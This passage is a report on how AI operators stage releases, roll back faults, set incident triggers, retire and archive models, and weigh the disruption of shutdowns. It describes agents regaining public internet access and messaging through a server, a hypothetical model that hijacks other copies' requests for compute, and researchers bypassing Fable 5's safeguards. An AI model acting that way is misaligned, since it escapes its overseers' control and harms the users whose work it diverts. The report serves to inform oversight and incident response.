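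Few companies would wait that long. Google advises running only one staged release at a time, because overlapping ones distort each other's results, so a company with daily releases cannot test each one for a week. A test should also last at least as long as the longest task. A web server finishes most requests within seconds, but an agent may work for days before its mistake appears.

A comparison with the old version cannot reveal a fault that both versions share. *Canary Analysis* (2018) describes Google's automatic system for these comparisons, which tests only whether the new version is meaningfully worse than the old one. A model could become slightly more flattering with each of ten updates and still pass every test. Google therefore recommends using fixed standards as well.

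### Faults that nobody measures

If monitoring recognises only 1 in 100 harmful answers, the hypothetical chatbot must handle about 300,000 requests for a 95% chance of detecting one, which takes a month at 1% of traffic. More traffic doesn't help if monitoring can't recognise any harmful answers. OpenAI first tested its April 2025 GPT-4o update on a small group of users, but it measured whether they liked the update rather than whether the model was sycophantic.

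Anthropic also tests changes on small groups, and in August 2025 it missed a fault that was common enough to find. From 5 August, its routing software sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, which made the answers to those requests worse. The error affected 0.8% of requests, so a sample of about 370 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

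Anthropic's evaluations missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users complained, but at first the company could not tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A staged release of the original change could not have prevented this twentyfold increase, because a different change caused it.

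Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three faults that passed the company's checks for different reasons in spring 2026. They affected Claude Code, its programming agent, and two related products. One came from a change on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster. The company's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence, which it accepted, but it misjudged how much this mattered and reversed the change on 7 April after users objected.

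On 26 March a bug began deleting Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce at Anthropic. Engineers fixed it on 10 April. On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt telling Claude to write less. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality, but a broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

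Each change reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. A gradual rollout can therefore limit how many people a fault harms but make the fault harder to diagnose. Anthropic has since promised longer trial periods, gradual rollouts and broader evaluations for changes that might reduce intelligence. The broader evaluations matter more than the gradual rollouts, because they found what the earlier tests had missed.

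Researchers do not know how much harm staged release prevents in AI systems. Alenezi found that the research on these engineering practices consists mainly of reviews, interviews, surveys and accounts from single companies, with few comparable experiments.

### Switching back and routing around a fault

Operators can roll back fastest by keeping two complete versions ready, one serving users and the other idle. Google calls this blue/green deployment. To roll back, they change a setting in the router, and users see no downtime. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, by comparison, took around a day.

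The arrangement needs twice the machines, which is a serious expense for large models. Anthropic, for example, spreads a single copy of one of its models across tens of chips or more. If the operator moves all users at once, it also can't compare the two versions over the same period, so it may mistake the difference between a weekend and a Monday for an effect of the new version. Switching back doesn't help if the old version has the same fault.

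Engineers can also build switches for single functions, so that an operator can turn off web browsing or memory and leave the rest running. Anthropic could fix Claude Code one setting or line at a time, without replacing the model or touching the API. Each switch is easy to use, but testing them together is hard because ten switches allow 1,024 combinations. The line about writing less, for example, caused harm only in combination with other prompt changes. Switches also don't fix a tendency that training has put into the weights, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

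Some functions can be removed gradually. In *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading*, Di, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested this on the company's ad-ranking models. Removing an input gradually avoided 50–55% of the performance loss that followed abrupt removal. Their software can automatically pause or reverse a removal when a measurement crosses a preset threshold.

The result does not transfer directly to language models. Meta's ranking models train continually on new data, so they adapt while the input fades, but a chatbot's weights normally stay fixed between releases. Full removal also takes 50 to 100 days at the usual rate of 1% to 2% a day, which may be acceptable for an outdated function but not for a dangerous one.

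Fallback routing retries a blocked request on another model. Anthropic's customers can name that model in the request, for instance Opus 4.8 as the fallback for Fable 5. Only blocked requests go to the fallback model, so nearly all users are unaffected, but those whose requests are blocked may get a weaker answer.

The fallback model also needs spare capacity. According to Anthropic's documentation, the API can skip the retry if, for example, the fallback model has reached its rate limit. That seems most likely in a large incident, when many requests need the fallback at once. Customers' software must also recognise refusals. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 returns a refusal as a successful response, not as an error. A program that checks only for errors could therefore pass an empty answer to its user.

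Some users would rather have no answer than one from a different model, for instance because they are comparing models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains how to turn automatic switching off. A flagged message then pauses the conversation until the user rewrites it or sends it to a less capable model. With either setting, a fault that the classifier misses still reaches the user.

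### Triggers, authority, contracts and notice

A company in the middle of an incident has financial reasons to delay its response, so O'Brien and colleagues want it to set triggers in advance. They propose a low threshold for gentle responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for shutdown. In one example, the trigger is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company calls an emergency meeting and restricts the model to safety-critical users. Everyone else gets a previous-generation model until the company fixes the problem.

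Thresholds that are too low produce false alarms, which staff learn to ignore. A threshold can also be far too high without anyone noticing, as in another of their invented scenarios. A model hijacks requests that users have sent to other copies of it, to get more computing power for its own task, and the users receive irrelevant answers. The company has set an automatic limit that cuts off nearly everyone when users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. But people see only about a tenth of the bad answers, because the rest go straight to other software. Even if people marked every bad answer they saw, the limit would take effect only when about 30% of all answers were bad.

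The scenario also shows why a company should name a decision-maker and a substitute. The incident happens at night, while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The leader of the security team checks the response plan and orders a complete shutdown without waiting for them.

More people can be given authority to make small corrections. O'Brien and colleagues point to the cord on Toyota's production lines that lets any worker pause production, and to Amazon's customer service staff, who can withdraw a product after reports of defects. This arrangement suits partial limits particularly well because an unnecessary limit does little harm and a colleague can lift it.

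Contracts with customers can remove other reasons to hesitate. Besides a clause that permits corrections, O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions to promises about uptime, the share of time a service is available. Without them, a developer that withdraws a dangerous model may be pressed to restore it. They also want developers to agree on refund terms in advance. Individual subscribers might receive credit for lost time, and businesses might receive money for lost income. These terms protect the developer better than they protect the people who depend on its customers. For example, a hospital's supplier could sign a contract that requires a backup system but still have a poor one.

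The developer should notify safety-critical customers first, with an explanation and a list of replacements, so it needs to know beforehand which customers these are. An email and a public announcement may be enough for individual subscribers. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) is an example of public notice. On 12 September 2025 the company announced on its status page that it had found the causes of the August faults and deployed mitigations, and on 17 September it declared the incident resolved and linked to a full technical account. But the routing fix did not finish reaching Amazon's Bedrock service until 18 September. A notice is more useful if it lists the services it covers.

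### Whether partial limits delay a necessary stop

The main objection is that an operator who has imposed a limit may feel that the problem is under control and put off a necessary stop. With the invented figures from the beginning of this section, even a careful operator could make this mistake. The limit leaves at most 80 units of harm an hour from the fault, and moving to a complete stop would add 95, so the operator would keep the limit even if certain the fault was real. This is correct if the limit prevents 60% of the harm. If it actually prevents only 20%, the remaining harm is 160 units an hour, and an operator sure of the fault should stop the system.

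The case for a partial limit then depends on how well the operator knows what the limit achieves, and early in an incident it may know very little. In July 2026, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, but its agents were back on the public internet within a day of the restart. O'Brien and colleagues seem to accept this. Only one of their three scenarios, the one with the cap on prompts, ends with a partial limit, and in that scenario the company knows what made the agents dangerous. In the leaked-model scenario, the company withdraws its own model completely.

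In the scenario of the hijacked requests, the partial limit causes a delay. Essential customers stay connected while the security team investigates until five in the morning, and about 15% of their requests still get unrelated answers. A wrong answer could be most dangerous for these customers. The team uses these customers' requests to find the cause, though logs from earlier in the night might have worked just as well.

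The best reply is that the alternative to a partial limit is often no action at all. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff thought stopping the test run was unnecessary, and it continued. If they had been able to cut the agents off from the one server they were using for messages, with almost no disruption, they might have done it on the same evidence. This would have interrupted the agents' communication more than a week earlier, though it would not have fixed everything.

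An operator can keep a limit from becoming a substitute for a stop by giving it a deadline, after which the system stops unless someone has shown that the limit works. The evidence should come from measuring the harm, since a count of blocked requests shows only that the limit is active. If the harm continues, or appears somewhere the limit does not cover, the operator should stop the system before the deadline.

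Even a short deadline may be too long for agents that can spread stolen credentials within half an hour. Stopping these systems first is safer, with partial limits used when they return: a small share of traffic is restored without the riskiest tools, and access widens as the evidence improves. Users unaffected by the fault would still lose service at first, but they could get some of it back before the repair is complete.

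## The case for keeping old versions and records usable

A successful correction, sudden or gradual, takes the faulty version out of use. This protects users, but other people may still need that version. A scientist may have published results about it, a company may have spent months testing a product with it, and someone may be contesting a decision based partly on its output. They can't reliably check those results, tests or decisions with a different model.

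Suppose a bank uses a language model to summarise loan applications. The bank refuses an applicant, and a year later she complains that her foreign name counted against her. The bank's log contains what the model wrote about her, but not what it would have written about the same application under another name. An auditor could test this by submitting the application a few hundred times under each name and comparing the summaries. This requires only statistical reproduction, but the auditor needs the version that the bank was using at the time. If the current version treats both names alike, future applicants benefit, but that is almost no evidence of how the earlier version treated hers.

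Businesses have a similar problem even before anyone complains. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, point out that a provider's update can silently change how a model responds to every prompt in a company's application. A system that passed its tests last week may fail them today, although nobody at the company has changed the code. In regulated fields, they argue, a company that uses AI to support decisions must be able to show that the system is auditable. They work for Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, and may have a commercial interest in the advice, but it is hard to dispute that a test result applies only to the version tested.

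### The withdrawal of Codex

OpenAI (2021) introduced Codex as a model that turned ordinary written instructions into code. According to *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API* (Willison, 2023), it was free during a beta of more than a year, and people used it for much more than programming. On a Monday in March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would end support that Thursday.

AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 computer-science papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. The count is rough because it leaves out unfinished papers and those published elsewhere, and because a paper can mention a model without depending on it. Even so, dozens of research groups had probably built something on Codex and had three days to finish their experiments.

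OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 as a replacement for Codex. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* said the newer model was probably better at coding, while AI Snake Oil said it was worse in some settings. Either difference makes it a poor substitute for Codex when checking old results. If an experiment fails on GPT-3.5, nobody can tell whether the original paper was wrong or the models differ. If GPT-3.5 is better, its success might seem to confirm a paper that exaggerated what Codex could do.

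After researchers protested, OpenAI let them apply for continued access to Codex. It decided who qualified, and offered access only "for a limited period of time", without saying how long. Keeping Codex available alongside GPT-3.5 for longer would have helped, even without permanent access. Researchers could have run the same tasks on both models and published the differences, so that later readers could relate Codex results to GPT-3.5 results.

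In 2025 OpenAI reused the name Codex for a coding agent and a command-line tool. Readers who see "Codex" in a paper now have to check the paper's date to know which product the name refers to.

### Pinning, retirement notices and change logs

Customers can protect themselves against silent updates by pinning a dated snapshot of a model instead of using an alias, a name that the provider redirects to newer models. For example, Google pointed the alias gemini-flash-latest at a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and at Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. Applications that used the alias got the new model without any work, but a researcher who collected data through it during May got a mixture of two models' answers. She could at least separate them using the dates in Google's change log.

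An operator that pins a model can still change the classifiers, routing, serving software and API around it. In August 2025, a routing fault at Anthropic damaged Sonnet 4's answers without any change to the model. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of 21 October 2026 rejects requests that set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Earlier API versions already rejected unusual temperatures for Claude 4.7 and later models. A researcher repeating a study that used a low temperature may therefore need both an old model and an old version of the API, and even then the outputs may not be identical.

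Snapshots are also available only for a limited time. As of November 2026, OpenAI promised at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and three months for image models and specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. When OpenAI retires a model, customers also lose the versions they have fine-tuned from it. These terms are better than in 2023, when AI Snake Oil reported that OpenAI maintained snapshots for only three months. But OpenAI does not always give the notice it promises. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, and a developer complained on its forum that three months' notice broke the rule.

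Anthropic has shortened the notice it gives before retiring a model. In 2024, its *Model Deprecations* promised six months' notice for most models and guaranteed that each new model would stay available for at least a year after launch. By December 2026, the company promised 60 days and listed only tentative retirement dates. Opus 3, whose retirement Anthropic announced in June 2025, was the last model to get six months' notice. Opus 4.5 got 60 days. Peer review often takes longer than 60 days, so a reviewer may ask for another experiment when the model it requires is no longer available.

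Google's promises are vaguer. Its *Gemini deprecations* lists the earliest possible shutdown dates and promises "advance notice" without saying how much. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, then deprecated it eight weeks later and began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The change log contains no earlier warning, though Google may have emailed customers. In September, Google had said it would keep serving its 2.5 models until further notice. About six weeks after saying so, it announced that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to 3.8 Flash from 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements.

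Automatically rerouting requests from a retired model to a newer one reduces disruption, but it can make records of which model answered inaccurate. If a customer calls a retired Claude model, the request fails and the customer's software may stop working. On Google's Gemini API, the software may keep working, but its logs may contain the name of a model that did not write the answers. An auditor who read those logs a year later could blame Gemini 3.7 Flash for something 3.8 had done. The risk would be small if every response included the name of the model that produced it and customers saved that name. Google does not reroute requests on all its services. On its separate cloud service, requests for a retired model typically return an error, according to Google Cloud.

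Services that sell the same model can retire it on different dates. Amazon's Bedrock sets its own dates for Claude, and a customer on Google's developer forum, in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, found different information for the same model on two Google services. These differences make it harder for customers to plan a move, but they occasionally help an investigator, who may find a retired version still running elsewhere.

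Records can disappear along with the models. OpenAI planned to shut down its stored prompts and evaluations dashboard on 30 November 2026. A company that had kept its prompts and test results only there needed to copy them out before then. In October, a user on OpenAI's developer forum asked whether anyone had archived outputs, logs or benchmark results from a 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5, and a month later nobody had replied.

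### Storage, controlled access and public service

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of models that see significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models, users' attachment to particular ones and the possibility that models themselves have interests. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories, but that people still needed practical ways to use the old models.

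An outside auditor can do very little with weights that are only stored. She has to persuade or compel the company to load them again, or ask its staff to run her tests and trust the results. She could at least verify that the company had kept the right file if it had published a cryptographic fingerprint at release. This is a short code computed from the file, and it would almost certainly change if even one weight did. Anthropic's commitment does not mention fingerprints, or the system prompts, classifiers and serving software that an auditor would need to restore the product people used.

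Controlled access lets approved researchers run the old version. They can change one detail of a request, such as the applicant's name, and measure how often the answer changes. Because the company knows who they are, it can also allow them tests it would not allow the public, such as running the model without its classifiers. The main weakness is that a company under investigation may get to choose its investigators. OpenAI could decide who got access to Codex, although researchers needed that access to check papers rather than to investigate the company.

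Anthropic retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but has kept it fairly widely available. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says all paying users of Anthropic's chat service can still use it. Others can request API access, which Anthropic intends to grant liberally. It has made no such promise for other models. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users loved its character and researchers found it interesting. An auditor would probably choose versions that had misbehaved, which users may have liked less.

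OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date by contacting its sales team. This could suit a company with a valuable product to protect, but a graduate student probably could not afford it.

If an old version stays publicly available, anyone can test it without asking permission or revealing what they suspect. Competing research groups can check each other's work, and the company can't easily distinguish an audit from ordinary use. However, testers see only what the company's software returns, and Ansari lists lying about which model is running as one of the threats from companies that serve models.

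The version that remains available may also differ from the one people used. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026 but kept it on the API. Kirgis and colleagues found differences between ChatGPT and the API, so tests of the API version would be imperfect evidence of what ChatGPT users had experienced. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5's API shutdown for 11 December 2026, a month before GPT-4o's. After that, outsiders will probably be unable to repeat the researchers' comparison with the original models.

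### The hidden safeguards of June 2026

An operator can make a version nearly useless for research without retiring it, by secretly changing its answers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its system card, the technical document released with a model, described a safeguard that would detect "requests targeting frontier LLM development" and respond by making the model less effective without telling the user. Such requests involve work on building the most capable language models, a broader category than the attempts to copy Fable 5 that WinBuzzer described.

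*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the explanation Anthropic gave when it apologised a few days later. People can probe a visible safeguard, for example by rewording a request until it gets through, so developers need time to make it robust. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, which allowed a quick release with "very few false positives", but it now called this "the wrong tradeoff". The visible replacement would send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as the cybersecurity and biology safeguards already did, and tell API customers why a request was refused. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to stop refusing this category of requests altogether.

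A hidden safeguard can badly distort research. In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher gives the model 100 AI engineering tasks, of which it would normally solve 80%. The safeguard detects 30 of them and reduces the success rate on those to 20%. The model solves about 56 of the other 70 tasks and 6 of the 30, so the researcher reports 62%. If the safeguard were visible, she could exclude the 30 tasks and correctly report 80% on the rest.

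A researcher might also misidentify the cause of a result. Some safety researchers study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A hidden safeguard could look very much like sandbagging, so they might attribute a filter's effect to the model's training. Results that the safeguard didn't affect also become doubtful, because nobody outside Anthropic can tell which ones they are. Outsiders can't check the company's claim about false positives for the same reason.

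Anthropic disclosed in the system card that the safeguard existed, which is better than complete secrecy, but researchers also need to know when it acted. If an operator has a good reason to hide a safeguard from attackers for a while, it could record every intervention and later give the records to the people whose requests were affected. Researchers could then correct their results, though some would already have published.

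### The cost of serving old models

Companies retire models mainly to free computing capacity for new ones. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Storage is a small part of the cost. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The chips are the expensive part, because an operator who wants to answer requests immediately has to keep the weights loaded on them even when nobody is using the model.

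An old model should therefore cost far less to run occasionally than continuously. If one copy needs 32 chips at $3 an hour each, running it all year costs about $840,000, while running it one day a month costs about $28,000 a year, plus staff time. In the comments on Zvi's post, one reader suggested restarting old models from time to time. Another expected this to cost nearly as much as running them continuously. The first replied that most of the expense comes from serving millions of users, unless the old software is hard to reinstall.

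The first reader is probably right about computing costs, but the exception matters more as models age. After several years, the chips and software that ran a model may no longer be in use. An auditor can do little with weights that nobody can run, so an archive should include the serving software, and someone should occasionally check that the whole system still starts.

Google has tried a cheaper alternative to keeping old models open to everyone. On 18 September 2026, it limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before, to preserve capacity for existing and new applications. This suits a business that wants to keep its product running, but it shuts out an auditor who becomes interested only after something has gone wrong, because she is a new user. An exception for auditors would add very little traffic.

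### Theft and known faults

Archived models can be stolen. The danger is probably modest for most retired models, because thieves could often legally download something comparable. It is much greater for a model that its developer withdrew because it was unusually good at hacking or designing pathogens, yet investigators may have the strongest reasons to examine that model. After the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, developers have good reason to keep archives off the networks where agents work.

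A sealed archive would reduce the risk. The company would encrypt the weights, store them on a machine with no network connection and divide the key among several people. But opening the archive takes time and exposes the weights while tests are running, and someone has to decide when to open it. If the company holds the whole key, outsiders have to rely on its promise to cooperate. A court or an independent custodian could hold part of the key, but would need security nearly as good as the company's.

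An old version also keeps its faults, including ways around its safeguards that people have discovered since its release. Customers who have pinned it may stay on it for years to avoid retesting their products. This is a strong argument against keeping a faulty version in public service, but auditors may need that version because of the fault. They can use it under controlled access while everyone else moves to a corrected version.

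A regulated business whose validated product depends on the faulty version is in a harder position, because it must either keep using a model with a known fault or rush to validate a replacement. A long notice period may not help. OpenAI reserves the right to shorten notice for safety or compliance reasons, and Fable 5's customers on Bedrock lost access almost immediately after the export control directive. Notice periods are therefore least dependable for dangerous versions, which auditors may most need to examine. Preserving those versions requires a commitment that still applies when the operator withdraws a model overnight.

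### Open-weight models for research

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by using open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. AI Snake Oil recommended this after the Codex withdrawal and gave BLOOM as an example, though it treated releasing weights as a complex question. The European Open Source AI Index argues that reproducible research requires strictly open-source models. Researchers who have the file can also share the exact version with critics, whatever happens to the company that made it.

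This works well for general questions, such as whether training on user approval tends to make models flatter people. It doesn't help someone investigating a particular closed product, because no experiment on BLOOM could establish what OpenAI's April 2025 update did to GPT-4o. The bank in the earlier example could choose an open-weight model and preserve the version behind every loan decision, but it would have to run and secure the model itself or find a host that would keep that version available.

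A developer could also release a model's weights when it retires the model. A user on OpenAI's forum asked for this before the company shut down Sora 2, its video generator. Releasing the weights would remove the developer's cost of serving the old version and give auditors lasting access. But the developer could never withdraw the model again, so this suits only models that would do little harm no matter who used them.

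## How much a shutdown or forced model change disrupts users

How readily an operator should stop a system depends on what its users lose while it is off. The operator can count failed requests but doesn't know what people wanted the answers for, or whether they got them elsewhere. The best evidence comes from sudden withdrawals, which let researchers compare people who lost a model with people who kept it, or the same people's work before and after the withdrawal.

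### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday. It ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

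The government had ordered a restriction, but Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models kept running. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, American customers might have kept access to both models.

Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded the cut-off as a customer. His script sent Fable 5 a greeting through the API about once a minute. The last reply came just before 9:58 pm Eastern time, and a minute later the API returned an error message recommending Opus 4.8. Willison had read Anthropic's statement by 9:01 pm, so a customer who saw it that early had about an hour on a Friday evening to prepare.

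The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this claim. If the claim is true, the shutdown prevented very little harm, because anyone who wanted this help could get it from models that were still running.

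On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that these included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, more than 18 days after Willison's script failed. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to wait longer, though Anthropic promised to re-enable their access "as quickly as possible".

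Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a stricter classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging and sends them to Opus 4.8, an older model, so the disruption continued for programmers whose ordinary requests were rerouted. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained within days that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks than before.

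Businesses could not always switch immediately to the model named in the error message. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients to check validation procedures, data-handling restrictions and promises to customers before moving work to another model. It also told them to search their software for aliases and routing rules that might still lead to Fable 5, since some integrations adopt the newest model automatically and a company could have been using the suspended model without having chosen it.

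Anthropic apologised for the disruption but gave no figures for it. It described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which presumably counts everyone who could use the model. Nobody had been using it for more than three days, and most customers could return to whatever they had used the week before. The suspension is therefore a poor guide to the disruption if a company suddenly withdrew a model that people had built on for a year.

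### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Economists have measured some effects of an older shutdown. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority found that ChatGPT violated privacy law and banned it, and Italians lost official access for about four weeks. The economists treated the ban as a natural experiment, an event outside their control that removes something from one group but not from a similar one.

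Their usual method is difference-in-differences. Suppose Italian programmers' output falls by 10% after the ban, while output in comparable countries falls by 2% over the same days, perhaps because of a holiday. The researchers subtract the second change from the first and attribute the remaining 8 percentage points to the ban. This works only if output in both places would have changed in the same way without the ban.

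With this method, *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the same event and got a more complicated result. According to *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of this research, less experienced developers produced more and better code without ChatGPT. Both findings can be true, since average output can fall while beginners improve, so an estimate of disruption can depend heavily on whose work the researchers measure.

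Both studies probably understate the effect of losing AI tools completely. Italians could get round the ban with a VPN, which makes a connection seem to come from another country. *Beyond Code* found that the use of VPNs and similar tools rose, though its data covered all internet users, not just developers. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, kept working. Some developers therefore lost only one of their AI tools and could get it back with a little effort.

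Investors seem to have expected far more damage. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI lost about 9% of their market value relative to companies with less. Smaller firms suffered more. A share price reflects expected profits over many years, so this figure probably includes the fear that the ban would last or that regulators would ban other tools, and it doesn't measure the value of the work lost in April.

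All these results date from when ChatGPT was four months old. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an early study of the ban, noted that nobody had reliable data on how widely people used ChatGPT, and that the ban might have no systematic effect on productivity.

People have since become much less willing to work without AI. METR (2026) had found that AI tools made experienced software developers about 20% slower in early 2025. When it began a larger experiment that August, so many developers declined to take part rather than work without AI that METR considers the results unreliable. These developers may not get less done without the tools, given the earlier finding, but an operator planning a stop should expect stronger objections than Italian developers raised in 2023.

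### Outages lasting hours

Ordinary technical failures are a steadier source of evidence. Wenbin Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 outage incidents at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026. At the 17 companies that make their own models, the 709 disruptions that lasted between one hour and a day averaged a little over three and a half hours.

He then looked at how these outages affected automated traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain. These traders are an unusual group, but the blockchain records both the release of each new trading program and the trades it makes, so one can separate the effect on building software from the effect on running it.

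On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of traders releasing a new program fell to an estimated 67% of its usual level. Two days later it was 66%, and on the third day it rebounded. Wenbin Wu's explanation is that an interruption during final testing delays that day's release, while an interruption during writing delays one planned for a day or two later. Releases of programs unrelated to trading did not fall, so a general slowdown on the blockchain is unlikely to explain the drop.

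During outages, programs already in use kept making most kinds of trade at about the usual rate. This is expected, because a trading program has to react within milliseconds and a call to a language model takes seconds. But one kind of trade, in which the trader repays a borrower's debt in return for discounted collateral, fell below its normal level, and the study does not explain why. The blockchain does not record who uses AI, so the study infers this from the timing. Traders who switched to another provider during an outage would make the effect look smaller.

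This contrast helps in judging other shutdowns. A company that uses a model to write its software could lose the model for a day and mostly suffer delays, but if another company's software calls the model for every customer, that software would fail immediately. The second company could lose much more, even if both send the same number of requests.

Some users keep part of the benefit when the model is off. Wenbin Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of customer-support agents who had worked with an AI assistant for several months. The agents kept their faster pace when the assistant went down, which suggests that they had learned from its advice. A new employee would presumably have had less skill to rely on.

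Researchers have also found that outages affect the stock market. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, examined trading on US exchanges while ChatGPT was down. According to their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025), returns varied less and trades moved prices less during outages, as one would expect if fewer investors were acting on fresh analysis. Outages affected trading more for companies that had just published news.

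A shutdown may mainly hurt people with fewer resources. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research finding that small investors began to trade in line with an AI reading of the news almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared, and stopped during outages. Short sellers, who bet on falling prices, had already traded that way for years, probably with their own software, which they would still have during an outage of a public service.

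These studies measure changes in activity, and a drop in activity does not always harm users. For example, an investor who could not consult ChatGPT for an afternoon may have avoided a bad trade. The outages were also all too short to show what happens when people have to replace a model permanently.

### The removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. When GPT-5 became the default on 7 August 2025, most users lost the older model without warning. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought it back as an option. The company announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, and did so on 13 February. By Yiwen Wu's count, the model had been in ChatGPT for 641 days, 451 of them as the default.

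*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 13% described practical dependence on the model, about 27% described emotional attachment to it, and some described both. Users who depended on it in practical ways said they had spent a lot of time learning its quirks and organising their work around its output. One, who used it as a partner in a creative business, called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business".

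Many of these users did not see GPT-5 as an acceptable fallback, even if it was more capable. Some found it less creative or disliked its manner, and others objected mainly to having had no choice. Lai found that posts describing the change as coercive tended to use the language of rights. Lai compared the posts' wording largely by matching phrases, which cannot prove that coercion caused the protest. But the result suggests that OpenAI could have avoided some of the anger by keeping the old model available for a while, instead of removing it and restoring it a few days later.

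Yiwen Wu followed the movement for much longer, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, about 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 28% described it as irreplaceable, and 11% mentioned personalised support or a shared working history. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% for continued access, and about 1% for compensation or some other remedy.

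Neither sample can show how many people the change harmed. The posts in the larger study came from 6,270 accounts, roughly one for every 80,000 of the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in April 2025. People who moved to GPT-5 without trouble had no reason to use the hashtag. The percentages are shares of posts, not people, and each account posted almost ten times on average, so a few very active accounts could have shifted the results. The coding is also provisional. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, sorted the posts into categories. When the study appeared, one person had independently checked 200 posts, and that check covered only the coding of reasons.

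The samples can show the kind of loss that occurs, much of which a count of failed requests would miss. They also raise a doubt about how much notice periods help. The removal in August came without notice and the later retirement in February came with two weeks' notice, yet the number of posts was highest in February. This is not a fair test of notice, because by February the movement was better organised and the loss was permanent. But two weeks was evidently not enough to make the retirement acceptable to these users.

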